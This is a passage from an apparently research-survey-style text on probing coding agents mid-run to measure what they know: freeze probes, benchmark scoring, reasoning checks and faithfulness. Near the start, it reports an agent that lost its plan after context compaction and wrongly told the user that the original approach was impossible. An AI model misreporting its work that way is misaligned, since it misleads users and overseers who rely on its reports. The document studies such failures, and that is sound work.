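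Even an agent that remembers the facts may lose its plan. In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) examined a session in which an agent found a way to do exactly what the user wanted, but its context was compacted before it had built anything. The agent then produced a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible. Woolford and Suzuki reran the session many times from the moment before compaction. The agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs without compaction but often lost it after compaction, although one compaction method preserved the plan about twice as often as the two alternatives. They argue that questions about retained facts miss most of what users complain about after compaction. This was a single session with a fairly small model, but it is a good reason to ask the agent what it intends to do and why.

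**Everything open, effort measured.** In this counterpart of SPAM, the copy keeps its transcript and tools, so it should get most factual questions right, and the experimenter records how much work each answer takes. The number of tool calls and words the model generates before answering is a better measure than response time, which varies with server load. One agent might run a single test to find out whether the parser accepts two-digit years, while another searches a dozen files. The first seems to know the code better, but it might just be less careful, so the count means little without the accuracy. Comparisons between different models are risky because some check everything twice.

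The cut transcript most resembles Endsley's blank screen, but in ordinary work the agent faces that situation only after compaction. With the tools off and the transcript intact, the copy has the same information that the original will use to choose its next action, so this is the best main condition for testing whether the agent's account matches the task state. The other two conditions are better for narrower questions about how well the agent handles compaction and how easily it can find things out.

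### Scoring the freeze at step 14

In the invented example, the experimenter runs all 40 tests in a copy of the container. Ten now give a different result than they did at the start of the run. The forked agent, with its tools off, has to name the tests whose results have changed. It names nine, of which six are right and three are wrong, so it misses four of the changed tests and correctly leaves out 27 of the 30 unchanged ones.

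The hit rate H is 6/10 = 0.6, and the false-alarm rate F is 3/30 = 0.1. The formula for A′, the sensitivity score used in SACRI, gives:

A′ = 0.5 + (0.6 − 0.1)(1 + 0.6 − 0.1) / (4 × 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.5 + 0.75 / 2.16 ≈ 0.85

The agent classified 33 of the 40 tests correctly, or 82.5%. An agent that always answered "nothing has changed" would score 75%, but its A′ would be only 0.5, like that of a SACRI operator who always answers "same".

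A score from one freeze is approximate. One more hit would raise A′ to 0.88, and one fewer would lower it to 0.81. Tests also tend to fail in groups. If all four missed tests involve two-digit years, the agent has probably overlooked one fact, not four, so it is worth checking which tests it missed before interpreting the score.

Questions with fixed options need a correction for guessing. Suppose the agent answers a set of two-choice questions, such as whether a given test passes or fails, and gets 75% right. If p is the share of correct answers and k is the number of options, the corrected score is:

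(p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k) = (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

An agent that knew half the answers and tossed a coin for the rest would get half of those right, for a total of 75%. The correction assumes that guesses are like coin tosses. If the experimenter asked of each of the 40 tests whether it had changed, an agent that always answered "no" would also get 75%, and would receive the same corrected score as one that knew half the answers. Choosing questions so that "yes" and "no" are each correct half the time avoids this problem.

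Putting the same question to 20 copies can help too, because an agent that is guessing will tend to give different answers. But an agent that always says "no" will also be consistent, so the questions still have to be balanced. The 20 answers also come from one run of one task, so they can't replace testing the agent on more tasks.

### Comparing the state, the reasoning and the answer

The scoring so far compares the probe answer with the task state. The experimenter can also check whether the answer agrees with what the agent wrote before the freeze. In the example, one of the 40 tests checks that the parser accepts 29 February 2024. This leap-day test fails in the fresh run and has failed throughout the agent's run. The agent mentioned the test at step 11, and the experimenter asks the copy about it at step 14.

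| Stated reasoning at step 11 | Probe answer at step 14 | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Test fails (correct) | Test fails (correct) | The agent's account of this fact is accurate, though it may be wrong about the cause |
| Test passes (wrong) | Test fails (correct) | The agent corrected itself after step 11, or the copy did so while answering |
| Test fails (correct) | Test passes (wrong) | The agent lost track of the fact, misread the question or tailored its answer |
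| Test passes (wrong) | Test passes (wrong) | The agent has a persistent false belief, which may well affect its next steps |

The second row is the easiest to misread. The copy may have noticed the failure only because of the question, in which case the original still believes that the test passes and may soon submit its work. Someone who saw only the probe answer would conclude that the agent knew about the failure. Asking another copy, taken just after step 11, the same question would narrow down the possibilities. If that copy also answers correctly, the evidence was already in the record when the agent made its mistake, and a question was enough to make the copy notice it.

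The comparison also depends on when the agent made each statement. If the test had passed at step 11 and then broken at step 13, the reasoning in the second and fourth rows would have been correct when the agent wrote it, so the experimenter has to check the reasoning against the snapshot from step 11 as well as the one from step 14. Often the agent will never have mentioned the fact, so there will be nothing to compare. A correct answer then shows only that the copy could work out the fact, not that the original had it in mind.

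Stated reasoning is an incomplete guide to what directs the agent. Zhuo and Liu (2026), in *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent*, studied 408 runs in which an agent explored unfamiliar code. They treat the records as evidence of what the agent chose to read and when it decided to stop, not as a direct view of its internal state. So even when the agent's reasoning agrees with its answer to the probe, both may differ from what determines its next action.

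A correct answer also does not prove that the earlier reasoning was correct, even in the first row of the table. Suppose the agent wrote at step 11 that the leap-day test fails because the parser swaps the day and the month, but the parser actually reads them in the right order and assumes that February always has 28 days. Both explanations imply that the test fails, so the copy answers correctly whichever one it relies on.

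A better question has a different answer under each explanation. If the parser confused day and month, it would also reject "28/02/2024", since there is no 28th month. If it only has the length of February wrong, it will accept that date. The experimenter can ask the copy what will happen and then run the parser. An answer of "rejected" would confirm that the copy has the wrong explanation. An answer of "accepted" would suggest that it has the right one, but the copy might have found the real cause only by rereading the code in its transcript after being asked. The original's next edit would help show whether the original had found it too. If the original swaps the day and the month, it is still acting on the wrong explanation, however well its copy answered.

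## Stopping code agents to ask: what the answers show and what the asking changes

Researchers have stopped agents in mid-run to ask what they know. Some questioned the working agent itself instead of a copy, so the questions could affect the rest of the run. Theory of Code Space, a benchmark that Sapunov released in March 2026, is the fullest attempt so far with code agents. Its agents explore a codebase but never edit it, so it tests how well they come to understand unfamiliar code but not whether they can keep track of their own changes.

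### A map after every three actions

Each run places an agent in a Python codebase of 27 to 30 files. A program generates the codebase, so the experimenter knows its exact structure. The files have names like "mod_a.py", so the agent can't guess what a module does from its name. The agent can take up to 20 actions, which include listing directories, opening files, searching, and inspecting functions or classes. Most models opened 12 to 14 files, less than half of the code.

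After every three actions, the agent must record its current understanding of the architecture as JSON, a structured text format. The agent lists the modules, their purposes, how they connect, how confident it is, and which rules the code must obey. Twenty actions allow six of these stops.

The main score covers the connections, or edges, between modules. One of the generated codebases is a text-processing pipeline, in which a runner program passes a text through a series of stages. The edges come in four types, and the three codebases used for the published results contain 224 of them:

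| Edge type | What connects the two modules | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Import | One file names the other in an import statement | 150 |
| API call | Code in one module calls a function that the other offers | 39 |
| Data flow | The output of one module becomes the input of the other, often by way of the runner | 16 |
| Registry wiring | A configuration file tells the program to load a module, with no import statement | 19 |

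A simple parser can find the imports, but to find a data flow, the agent has to follow a value from one stage, through the runner, into the next.

The F1 score combines precision (P), the share of reported edges that really exist, with recall (R), the share of existing edges that the agent reported:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a codebase has 75 edges and the agent reports 40, of which 36 are real. Its precision is 0.90, its recall is 0.48 and its F1 is about 0.63. F1 penalises both an agent that reports only the few edges it is sure of and one that lists every connection it can think of.

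GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.676 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.664. The best of the simple rule-based programs, which opens configuration files first, scored 0.577, and a program that opened files at random scored 0.538. The models led the best rule-based program by about 10 points, but they also found API calls and data flows, which no rule-based program did. In an early round of runs, Claude found all 19 registry connections and added no false ones, while the program that reads configuration files found the same 19 and added 38 false ones. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the scores now matter less than what the method can reveal.

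The main advantage of repeated probes over a test at the end is that they produce a series of maps. Gemini 2.5 Flash never dropped a correct edge from one map to the next. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the larger model, drew a reasonable map early on, then lost 12 correct edges between two consecutive probes. A single map at the end could not show whether an agent never found those edges or found them and later left them out.

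In the benchmark's standard setup, earlier maps stay in the agent's context, so the 12 edges were presumably still there in writing when Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a map without them. The model may have started a new summary from scratch and stopped too soon, rather than forgotten the edges. This is also how gonzoml explains Gemini 3 Flash's tendency to list only its latest finds. Asking a forked copy directly about a missing edge, for example whether one named module imports another, could test this. A correct answer would mean that the model could still find the edge but had failed to write it down.

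Low scores raise the same doubt. In the early runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash opened 13 files, and its choices showed that it was following chains of imports, yet it reported only 32% of the import edges. It may have understood more than it wrote, or it may have just read an import line and opened that file next, which doesn't require a lasting picture of how the files fit together.

### How much depends on the wording

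Each codebase also contains 15 or 16 planted constraints, such as a rule that the stages of a pipeline may not import one another. At first, every model scored zero on these. Claude listed eight constraints per codebase on average and GPT-5.3-Codex nearly six, but none matched a planted constraint in the form that the scoring required. After gonzoml added a definition of each field and some worked examples to the probe, Claude's F1 for constraints rose to 0.78 and GPT-5.3-Codex's to 0.74. gonzoml concluded that the low scores had come from the prompt rather than from the models' abilities.

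That is probably right but incomplete, because the clearer probe could have raised the scores in two ways. It told the agents how to write down what they knew, and also what to look for. An agent that learns after three actions that forbidden dependencies count towards its score has 17 actions left to search for them. There is some sign that this happened on one codebase. GPT-5.3-Codex opened four more pipeline stages after the more structured probe had exposed gaps in its map, and its F1 for edges was 0.636, compared with 0.392 under the old wording. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could keep the vague wording during the run and put the clear question to a fork of the agent at the end. A high score from the fork would mean that the agent had already seen enough to answer.

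The new wording also changed the edge scores, although the codebases and models were the same:

| Model | F1 with the first wording | F1 with the clearer wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.564 | 0.676 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.639 | 0.664 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.328 | 0.469 |

With the first wording of the probe, GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly worse than the best rule-based program and clearly worse than Claude, but with the second it beat both. The wording would therefore have changed which of the two models a developer chose. But nearly three quarters of GPT-5.3-Codex's improvement came from the single codebase where it opened the extra files, and there was only one run per codebase, so some of the gain may be luck.

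Narrower questions seem to be more robust. Xu and colleagues had the reference answers to 300 of their questions about repair tasks rephrased, then graded the same replies again. The grade changed for 11.7% of the answers from a reader with the full record and for 18.3% of those from a reader who had only the agent's reports. The average difference between the two readers changed by only one percentage point, and it stayed between 34.5 and 40 points when two different models took turns writing and answering the questions. The grade for a single answer can therefore depend a good deal on how the reference answer is phrased, even when the average difference hardly does. Asking which test scripts the agent created and what each was for also leaves less room for misunderstanding than asking for a description of an entire architecture.

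### What a question gets out of an agent

The same study gives a good reason to question the agents directly. The forked agents answered 93.6% of the questions correctly, while a reader who had only the agents' reports to the user could answer 52.0%. Seeing everything the terminal had displayed raised this to 73.6%. Even at the end of 30 runs in which the repair passed hidden tests, the reports were enough to answer only 57.1% of the questions, compared with 91.9% for the full record.

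In one run on Django, a framework for building websites, the agent noticed that sites with certain custom user accounts could crash when a user changed their password and then visited from another device, instead of logging the user out. The agent's progress reports never explained this. More often, reports mentioned something but gave too little detail. Two people who examined a sample of the missing information attributed 55% and 59% of it to this lack of detail, and smaller shares to facts the reports left out completely.

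An actual supervisor would not do as well as the 93.6% suggests, because Xu and colleagues used a model that had read the whole record to write the questions. A supervisor who had seen only the reports would have no reason to ask about passwords and second devices. Still, there is some evidence that the answers would be useful. When a model played the supervisor, a fact missing from the reports changed its next instruction 18.9 percentage points more often than a fact it already had, though it was less clear that the new instruction used that fact.

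### Moving the furniture

Theory of Code Space takes its design from *Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), in which models explored several simulated rooms with a 90-degree field of view. The models received either short text descriptions ("chair is front-left and near") or images, and their only task was to learn the layout. At each step, the researchers asked them for a map of the objects' positions and orientations. The models also had to identify the areas they had not yet seen. This is useful because a blank area on a map could otherwise mean either that the room is empty there or that the model never looked.

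The maps helped to explain why the models did badly. In the image version, the models misjudged some objects at first sight, and their overall maps got worse as they explored. They were also weak at exploring. Simple programs covered the rooms in about nine steps, while the models needed at least 14 and produced no better maps. On later questions about the layout, GPT-5.2 scored 57% when given a ready-made record of an exploration and 46% when it had to explore for itself. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell less, from 60.5% to 57.3%.

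In the experiment most relevant to code agents, Zhang and colleagues moved or turned some of the objects after the exploration and let the models look again. The models often kept reporting the old positions even after observing the new ones directly, which the researchers call belief inertia. This happened with text but was much worse with images. An agent that reruns a test, sees it fail and continues to describe it as passing would be making the same kind of mistake.

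Theory of Code Space has a planned phase in which the architecture changes, but gonzoml had not run it when the results came out. In the published runs the code stays the same, so an answer can be incomplete or mistaken but never out of date. In ordinary use, though, code agents change the code they are working on with every edit. The results therefore don't show how well an agent would answer just after a change, when a freeze probe would be most valuable.

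*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), another study of agents in simulated environments, checked whether such answers match the agent's reasoning. It asked agents yes-or-no questions about particular objects during a run and compared each answer with the thought the agent wrote at the next step. When the thought implied "no", the answer had also been "no" 96.0% of the time. Agreement was also high for "yes", so the result can't be explained by a probe that always produces "no". The paper concludes that the probe brings out the agent's beliefs without much distortion. That follows only if the question and answer were no longer in the agent's context when it wrote the thought. Models tend to stay consistent with what they have just written, so an agent that can still read its own "no" may well repeat it.

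### Does stopping change how people work?

The same worry about human operators is much older. Endsley, in *Direct Measurement of Situation Awareness in Simulations of Dynamic Systems*, tested whether freezing a simulation, or just knowing that it might freeze, affects how pilots fly. Six former military fighter pilots, with an average of 2,803 flying hours, flew simulated missions against four computer-controlled aircraft. Each pilot flew 15 trials, for a total of 90. In five of the 15, the pilot knew that the simulation would not stop. In the other ten, the pilot knew that it might, and in five of those it stopped once, for two minutes.

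Pilots shot down almost the same number of enemy aircraft in all three conditions (F(2, 87) = 0.15, p = 0.861). They died slightly more often when they expected a stop that never came, but the difference was not significant (F(2, 87) = 1.53, p = 0.223). Endsley concluded that SAGAT does not intrude on performance.

That conclusion is too strong for an experiment with only 30 trials per condition. If the pilots were shot down in about half of them, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two conditions is roughly 25 percentage points. The true difference would have to be around 35 points to be detected four times out of five. The study is good evidence that stopping doesn't ruin a pilot's performance, but it could easily have missed a 10-point rise in losses. The analysis also treated the 90 trials as independent, although they came from only six people. Differences between strong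 and weak pilots were therefore counted as random variation, which can hide a small effect of the stops.

A result close to zero can also mislead because a probe can have opposing effects that offset each other. In two of its experiments, the thesis *Cognitive factors mediating situation awareness* added freeze probes and questions during the task to a test of how well drivers recognise and anticipate hazards. It found that interruption had a negative effect and reorientation had a positive one, meaning that a question can direct people to something they should be watching. A pilot might lose track of the situation during a freeze but return with a useful reminder to check the fuel, leaving the number of kills unchanged even though the probe had changed how the pilot flew.

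### Does stopping change how agents work?

Theory of Code Space includes a direct test of this, in which two models explored the same three codebases under different conditions. In the standard condition, the agent's answers to the probes stayed in its context. In another, there were no probes during the exploration. In a third, the agent answered the probes as usual, but its answers did not remain in its context. These are the F1 scores for edges:

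| Condition | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Answers kept in context | 0.676 | 0.469 |
| No probes | 0.538 | 0.480 |
| Answers removed | 0.464 | 0.401 |

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 14 points higher when its earlier probe answers stayed in view than when it was not probed. gonzoml suggests that the model used the maps in those answers as working memory. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not get this benefit for edges, but keeping the maps in view helped it find constraints. If gonzoml is right, probes also let models take notes, and some models use their notes better than others.

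The benchmark's paper describes probing as free of interference in one place and calls the probes active interventions in another. The second description clearly fits the standard condition better, because the agent can reread its own map, notice a gap and open four more files, so its behavior is no longer what it would have been without the probe.

With the answers removed, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 7.4 points lower than it did without probes, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 7.9 points lower. These drops are puzzling because removing the answers should reduce interference, and if no trace of a probe remained, the scores should match those without probes. Something may have remained, such as the question without its answer, and disrupted the agent, much as interruption hurt the drivers. The drops could also be due to chance, since two models would move in the same direction half the time by luck alone.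 But if chance can shift these averages by seven or eight points, GPT-5.3-Codex's 14-point gain is less impressive than it looks.

The experiment is too small to decide between these explanations, because every score in the table averages three codebases with one run on each. Under the first wording, GPT-5.3-Codex's F1 ranged from 0.392 on one codebase to 0.719 on another. If the score on a single codebase moved from one end of that range to the other, the average would change by 11 points. Nobody has published how much the score varies when the same agent explores the same codebase twice. If it varies about as much as GPT-5.3-Codex's scores did between codebases (a standard deviation of around 0.16), detecting a 14-point difference four times out of five would take about 20 runs per condition, and detecting a seven-point difference would take about 80.

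The gain may also come partly from practice. The final score depends on a JSON map, and an agent that has already written several has practised the format. The benchmark did not include a coding task after the exploration, such as adding a new stage to the pipeline, so it is unclear whether agents that produced better maps also understood the code better. A coding task would be a fairer comparison because none of the agents would have practised it.

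Probes could also explain part of why GPT-5.3-Codex's map scored 0.22 higher when it explored the code step by step than when it received all the files at once. Gemini 2.5 Flash's map scored 0.23 lower when it explored. gonzoml suspects that nearly 30 files at once were too much for GPT-5.3-Codex. But an exploring agent can also work from the maps it wrote for earlier probes. If the agent that received everything at once wrote only one map, as much as 0.14 of the 0.22 could be due to the probes.

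The fixed interval breaks SAGAT's rule that freezes should come at random. An agent that has been stopped after its third and sixth actions can see the pattern in its context, and because the question is always the same, it can collect exactly what the next answer requires. This does little harm in Theory of Code Space, where the agent is instructed to build a complete understanding of the architecture, so preparing for the probe is nearly the same as doing the task. But an agent fixing a bug might use so many actions filling in the map that it has too few left to test the repair.

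Notes don't always help either, because an agent may trust them too much. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) examined how agents respond to a fresh work order for a step they have already finished. The researchers took 248 such moments from runs by one model and 227 from runs by a smaller one. They kept the history before each moment fixed and asked again, changing one thing at a time, such as the form of the request or where the agent could see the task state. The larger model checked whether the new order met its preconditions, but not whether the step still needed doing. To judge what was complete, it relied more on its own structured record of earlier actions than on the displayed state, so even an always-accurate checklist helped only partly. Naming the right step in the user's message helped most.

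A probe answer that stays in context differs from a record of actions, but both are structured statements in the agent's own words. If agents give them similar weight, a wrong answer could keep misleading the agent. Suppose an agent answers a probe at step 10 by saying that the refund tests pass, and the tests break at step 15. The agent might continue to rely on its earlier answer even with the new failure in context. The F1 scores cannot rule this out, because nothing in Theory of Code Space breaks partway through a task.

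The re-asking experiment also included a check that Theory of Code Space lacks. Before changing anything, the researchers repeated the original request, with the model set to choose its most likely output each time, and got the original outcome in at least 90% of cases. This shows roughly how much answers vary when the request stays the same, and a probe's effect is worth reporting only if it is larger. A similar check for code agents would let several unprobed copies continue from the same step and measure how far their work diverges.

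If the goal is only to measure, questioning a fork of the agent avoids most of these problems. A developer who wants the notes can still have the agent keep them, but should treat them as part of the agent's design and compare its finished work with and without them.

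## Checking an agent's reasoning step by step

A freeze probe examines a run at a few chosen moments. The main alternative, the step-level check, tests the reasoning or predictions an agent produces at single steps as it works. Many of these checks don't interrupt the agent, because its stated reasoning is already in the record. The checks differ most in what they compare the reasoning with. Some run the code, while others use a reference account of the task, look for conflicts within the agent's own text, or make the agent reason in a prescribed form and see whether its results improve.

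### Letting the result settle a forecast

*ANTE*, from October 2026, trains an agent to write a one-sentence summary of what it has established and what is still broken before every tool call. The agent then forecasts whether the check it is about to run will pass, fail or give no verdict, and whether the command will exit without an error. It labels the forecast "trust" or "abstain", but carries out the action either way. A fixed program checks the forecast against the result, so the method needs no judge model. In Endsley's terms, the summary covers perception and comprehension, and the forecast is a narrow kind of projection.

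The agent first learns the format by imitating 12,500 successful runs, with forecasts that the researchers filled in afterwards from the actual results. It then practises by attempting tasks from the same collections itself. Whenever a check comes back as a pass or a failure, the agent receives a small reward or penalty for its decision:

| Decision | Forecast | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Right | +α |
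| Trust | Wrong | −γ |
| Abstain | Right or wrong | −κ |

(A correct forecast that the command will crash earns nothing.) The designers choose a target accuracy, q*, and set the penalty from it:

γ = αq*/(1 − q*)

If a forecast has probability q of being right, trusting it has an expected value of qα − (1 − q)γ. This is positive only when q is greater than γ/(α + γ), which equals the target accuracy q* after substituting the formula for γ.

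Abstaining costs κ, however, so an agent that wants the highest reward should trust a forecast whenever that loses less than κ:

qα − (1 − q)γ > −κ, or q > q* − κ/(α + γ)

*ANTE* uses α = 0.05, γ = 0.0625 and κ = 0.02, which puts q* at about 0.56 and the break-even point at about 0.38. With a forecast that is 45% likely to be right, trusting loses about 0.012 on average and abstaining loses 0.02, so trusting is the better choice. The designers intended this effect. In the imitation runs, every step that runs a check is labeled "abstain", and the fee for abstaining pushes the agent to drop that habit before its forecasts are good. But it also makes "trust" a weak signal of confidence, because under these settings a perfectly trained agent would trust some forecasts that are more likely to be wrong than right.

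During practice, the largest model's accuracy on pass-or-fail forecasts rose from 44% to 69%. How good 69% is depends on how often the results were passes. In the imitation runs, 26,751 definite forecasts were passes and 15,925 were failures, so an agent that always forecast a pass would have matched about 63% of them. The mix during practice may have been different, but 50% is still the wrong baseline, for the same reason that a SACRI operator gets little credit for always answering "same".

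The same model, Qwen3-32B, solved 25.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with tests, before this training and 57.2% after it. Most of the improvement did not depend on forecasts. A matched baseline that imitated the same runs and practised in the same way, but wrote no summaries, forecasts or decisions, reached 51.0%, 6.2 points below the full method. About half of that 6.2-point gain remained when the researchers kept the forecasts but dropped the rewards for individual steps, and a version that wrote only a summary reached 52.4%. Repeated evaluations of each trained model gave standard errors of about one point, so chance in the testing does not explain the gain. The standard errors don't measure how much retraining the models would change the result. The smallest model gained only 2.8 points.

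The summary is the part that most resembles an answer to a freeze probe, but it is the only part that execution never checks, so it gets no direct training signal during practice. If the agent repairing the date parser wrongly blamed the leap-day failure on swapped days and months, it would still forecast the failure correctly and earn its reward.

Only 13.1% of the steps in the imitation runs included a check that passed or failed. Most other steps, such as reading a file, could show only whether the command ran without errors. The agent also chooses which checks to run, and therefore which forecasts it has to make. If it breaks refunds by changing a shared rounding function but never runs the refund tests, its forecasts won't reveal the error.

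### Comparing the reasoning with a reference

A reference account can be used to check parts of the reasoning that no single command can check. *RACE-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 528 requests for new features in 12 open-source Python projects, each with the change that the developers eventually accepted. From that change, the researchers reconstructed a five-part reference: the concepts in the request, the goal, the files to change, the functions to change and the order of the steps. To find out which files were necessary, they removed the changes to one file at a time and reran the tests. A language model, DeepSeek, wrote most of the descriptions. Another model audited 580 references and rejected 52, and two of the researchers agreed with 96 of the 100 audit decisions they reviewed.

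Three agents then attempted the tasks. A model summarised each agent's record in the same five-part form, and a combination of exact matching and a judge model compared the summary with the reference. The researchers agreed with this automatic evaluation in 97 of 100 runs. These are the results for the best agent, mini-SWE-Agent, which solved 70% of the tasks:

| Part of the reference | Patch passed the tests | Patch applied but failed the tests |
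|---|---|---|
| Goal (score out of 10) | 9.26 | 9.26 |
| Necessary files covered | 95% | 75% |
| Necessary functions covered | 84% | 58% |
| Steps covered | 53% | 28% |

The agent understood the goal equally well whether it succeeded or failed, but it covered less of the reference as the reference became more concrete. Across all three agents, failed patches covered 35.7% less of the reference than successful ones and contained 94.1% more elements that were not in the reference.

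Some of the relationship between reasoning scores and test results is built into the method, which weakens it as evidence that better reasoning leads to better code. Whenever an agent produced a usable patch, Liu and colleagues inferred the agent's files, functions and steps partly from the patch. A patch that leaves out a necessary file will therefore score badly on reasoning and probably fail the tests too, whatever the agent wrote. An agent could name all the right files in its reasoning, forget to edit one, and receive a lower reasoning score for a mistake in execution. The 97% agreement does not remove this problem, because the reviewers judged whether the scores followed from the reference and the record.

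A low score does not always mean poor reasoning. Successful patches matched only about half of the reference steps, presumably because there was often another good way to build the feature. A reference is therefore more useful for comparing many runs than for deciding whether an agent misunderstood its task in a particular run.

People can also build a reference from the run itself. *CodeTracer* (2026) traced failed runs backwards from the failing test, through the decisions that caused the error, to the first mistake. Two annotators who labelled the same runs agreed on that step with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The task is much harder for a model. Three leading models of the time had F1 scores between 16% and 19% when asked to find the faulty steps in the raw record. The paper's tool arranges the record as a tree and separates steps that change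 something from those that only look, which raised the scores to between 46% and 48%. Even with the tool, the models missed about half of the faulty steps, and more than half of the steps they picked out were not on the annotators' list.

According to the labels, 40% of the steps in unsolved tasks achieved nothing useful, compared with 22% in solved tasks. The agents' exploration was almost as useful in unsolved tasks as in solved ones, but they failed to act correctly on the relevant evidence they found. The paper calls this a comprehension bottleneck, and it does resemble the failure of an operator who reads every dial but misses what the readings mean together. However, the annotators knew how each run had ended, and hindsight may have made some reasonable steps look like mistakes.

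### Conflicts that an agent names and leaves unresolved

Pandya and colleagues, whose agent reversed two arrows in a causal network without asking why they were there, look within the run for strained coherence, a conflict that the agent acknowledges but does not resolve. This check needs neither an execution result nor a reference. An agent resolves a conflict if it gathers evidence that could decide the matter, argues for one side, or changes the plan to fit both. An agent that admits it is unsure and commits to the best available option does not show strained coherence.

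In one run, the agent had to recover lost database records from a log file. It noted at steps 15, 25 and 31 that the file was missing. At step 37 it wrote that it had searched thoroughly and named a sensible alternative, which was to work with the five records it had. At step 38 it ran another integrity check on the same database instead. At any of these steps, the agent would have correctly answered a freeze probe that asked whether the log file existed. The probe would have missed the failure because it tests what the agent knows about the task state, not whether the agent acts on that knowledge.

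The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each run, quoted the acknowledgement and the action that followed, and classified the conflict. Nobody compared its flags with human labels, so the evidence for their accuracy is indirect. Flagged runs failed about twice as often as the others, and this gap barely changed after the researchers excluded three runs used as examples in the judge's instructions. They also had a model rewrite the reasoning in eight flagged runs to remove words such as "however" and "contradicts", and the judge still flagged all eight.

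A simple word count did almost as well. When the researchers divided the runs by how often the reasoning contained words like "but", "wait" and "actually", the two groups' failure rates were 90% and 39%, a slightly larger gap than the judge produced. When each method was limited to flagging 16 runs, 15 of the runs flagged by the judge failed, compared with 14 of those flagged by the word count. A difference of one run is too small to show that the judge detects anything more specific than an agent in trouble. However, the judge also points to a particular conflict, which a reviewer can look up.

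The method depends heavily on how much the agent writes. In the third of runs with the least reasoning, the relationship reversed, and flagged runs failed less often than unflagged ones. Thirteen of the 43 runs in the second model family had no recorded reasoning. The judge also missed 13 of the 28 failures in the main experiment. An agent that doesn't notice a problem has no conflict to acknowledge, so its most serious misunderstandings may produce coherent text. In failed runs, the first flag typically came late, after 84% of the run.

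### Requiring reasoning to take a certain form

A developer can require an agent to write out specific parts of its reasoning, rather than judging whatever it writes. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, call their version semi-formal reasoning. The agent must decide whether two patches would give the same test results, and it can read the repository but not run its code. It fills in a template with what each patch changes, the result it expects from each test under each patch and why, and a conclusion that follows from these claims. If it concludes that the patches differ, it must name a test that shows the difference.

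Two patches changed how Django prints two-digit years, and one of them called a function named "format". An agent reasoning freely assumed this was Python's built-in function and declared the patches equivalent. When the agent had to trace the call, it found that the same file defined its own "format", which expects a date, not a number, so the patch would crash.

On 170 deliberately difficult pairs, the template raised accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%, but the agent took 2.8 times as many steps, so some of the improvement may come from extra reading rather than the structure. The template helped less with catching bad patches. Accuracy rose from 78.0% to 93.0% on equivalent pairs, but only from 78.6% to 82.9% on pairs that differed. The percentages imply that about 70 pairs differed, so the agent spotted roughly three more of them with the template. In another test, the agent compared 200 ordinary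 patches with a known correct solution and could read the relevant tests. Accuracy was 93.0% with the template and 87.0% without it.

Ugare and Chandra checked only the final yes-or-no answers against test results, which is stronger validation than agreement with a judge model. They didn't score the individual claims, because that would take expert review. They describe the template as a certificate that keeps an agent from skipping cases, but when they analyzed the remaining errors, they found agents that had assumed what a function did without fully tracing it, despite the instructions. In another case, the agent carefully traced five functions but missed later code that already handled the problem, and gave a confident wrong answer. A reader could easily find such an answer more convincing than a vague one. The template helped Claude Opus 4.5 find bugs in a sample of Java projects but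 made Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly worse.

Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution*, first measured how often agents reason about code without being told to. They searched 7,955 runs from six agents for passages in which the agent worked out what a piece of code would do before acting, and found some in 67% of the runs. Those runs solved 69.8% of their tasks, against 50.8% for the others. Three people checked 120 of the classifications, and their majority view matched 112. Easy tasks alone cannot explain the difference in solve rates, because such reasoning was somewhat more common on hard tasks. The difference may still partly reflect the agents' design, since one agent was instructed to analyse code at every stage and did so in every run.

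The same researchers then built DeskCheck, which makes the agent simulate the code by reasoning through it at four stages: finding the fault, repairing it, comparing the patch with each requirement and choosing the tests. In one task, a function had to raise an error if the program's parent process called it. The ordinary agent wrote a slightly wrong condition, spent 14 steps trying to set up a test with several processes, then gave up and submitted the patch untested. DeskCheck wrote the same faulty patch, but simulating a call from the parent process showed that no error would occur, and it corrected the condition.

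DeskCheck solved more of the 731 problems in SWE-bench Pro, a harder set whose fixes often span several files, with all three models:

| Model | Ordinary agent | DeskCheck |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 54.7% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 53.1% | 59.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.8% | 51.2% |

The extra cost was between 2 and 28 cents per problem. Luck accounts for only a small part of the gain. When Liu and colleagues gave the ordinary agents two more attempts at the 220 problems that only DeskCheck had solved, they solved 37. In a smaller test on 100 problems, the success rate was 53% with no enforced reasoning and rose to 56%, 58%, 61% and 68% as the researchers restored it one stage at a time. The first three increases were only two or three problems each, so the overall rise is more convincing than the ranking of the stages.

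Better results do not show that the simulations were correct, and the researchers leave checking them for future work. Some signs suggest that many were wrong. When DeskCheck compared patches with the requirements, it reported 804 violations across the three models, and the repair stage dismissed 262 of these as false alarms. Nearly half of the 262 patches went on to pass. A tester could check some simulations by running the code on the same input. Each checked simulation would then be similar to a probe answer known to be true or false. This check would be hardest in the cases where simulation is most useful, such as the task where the ordinary agent could not get its test to run.

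The hidden tests that decide success can also be wrong. With MiniMax-M3, both agents failed the same 234 problems, but three human evaluators judged DeskCheck's patches for 94 of them correct. Some hidden tests called functions by names that the task description never mentioned. Such errors affect any experiment that uses final success to validate an agent's reasoning. Asking the agent in a freeze probe whether a named test passes avoids them, because the test's result is a fact about the task state even if the test is unfair.

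### Is the written reasoning faithful?

Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. This is different from being right about the code. An agent might give an accurate explanation of a bug after choosing its fix for another reason, such as a familiar pattern in the error message.

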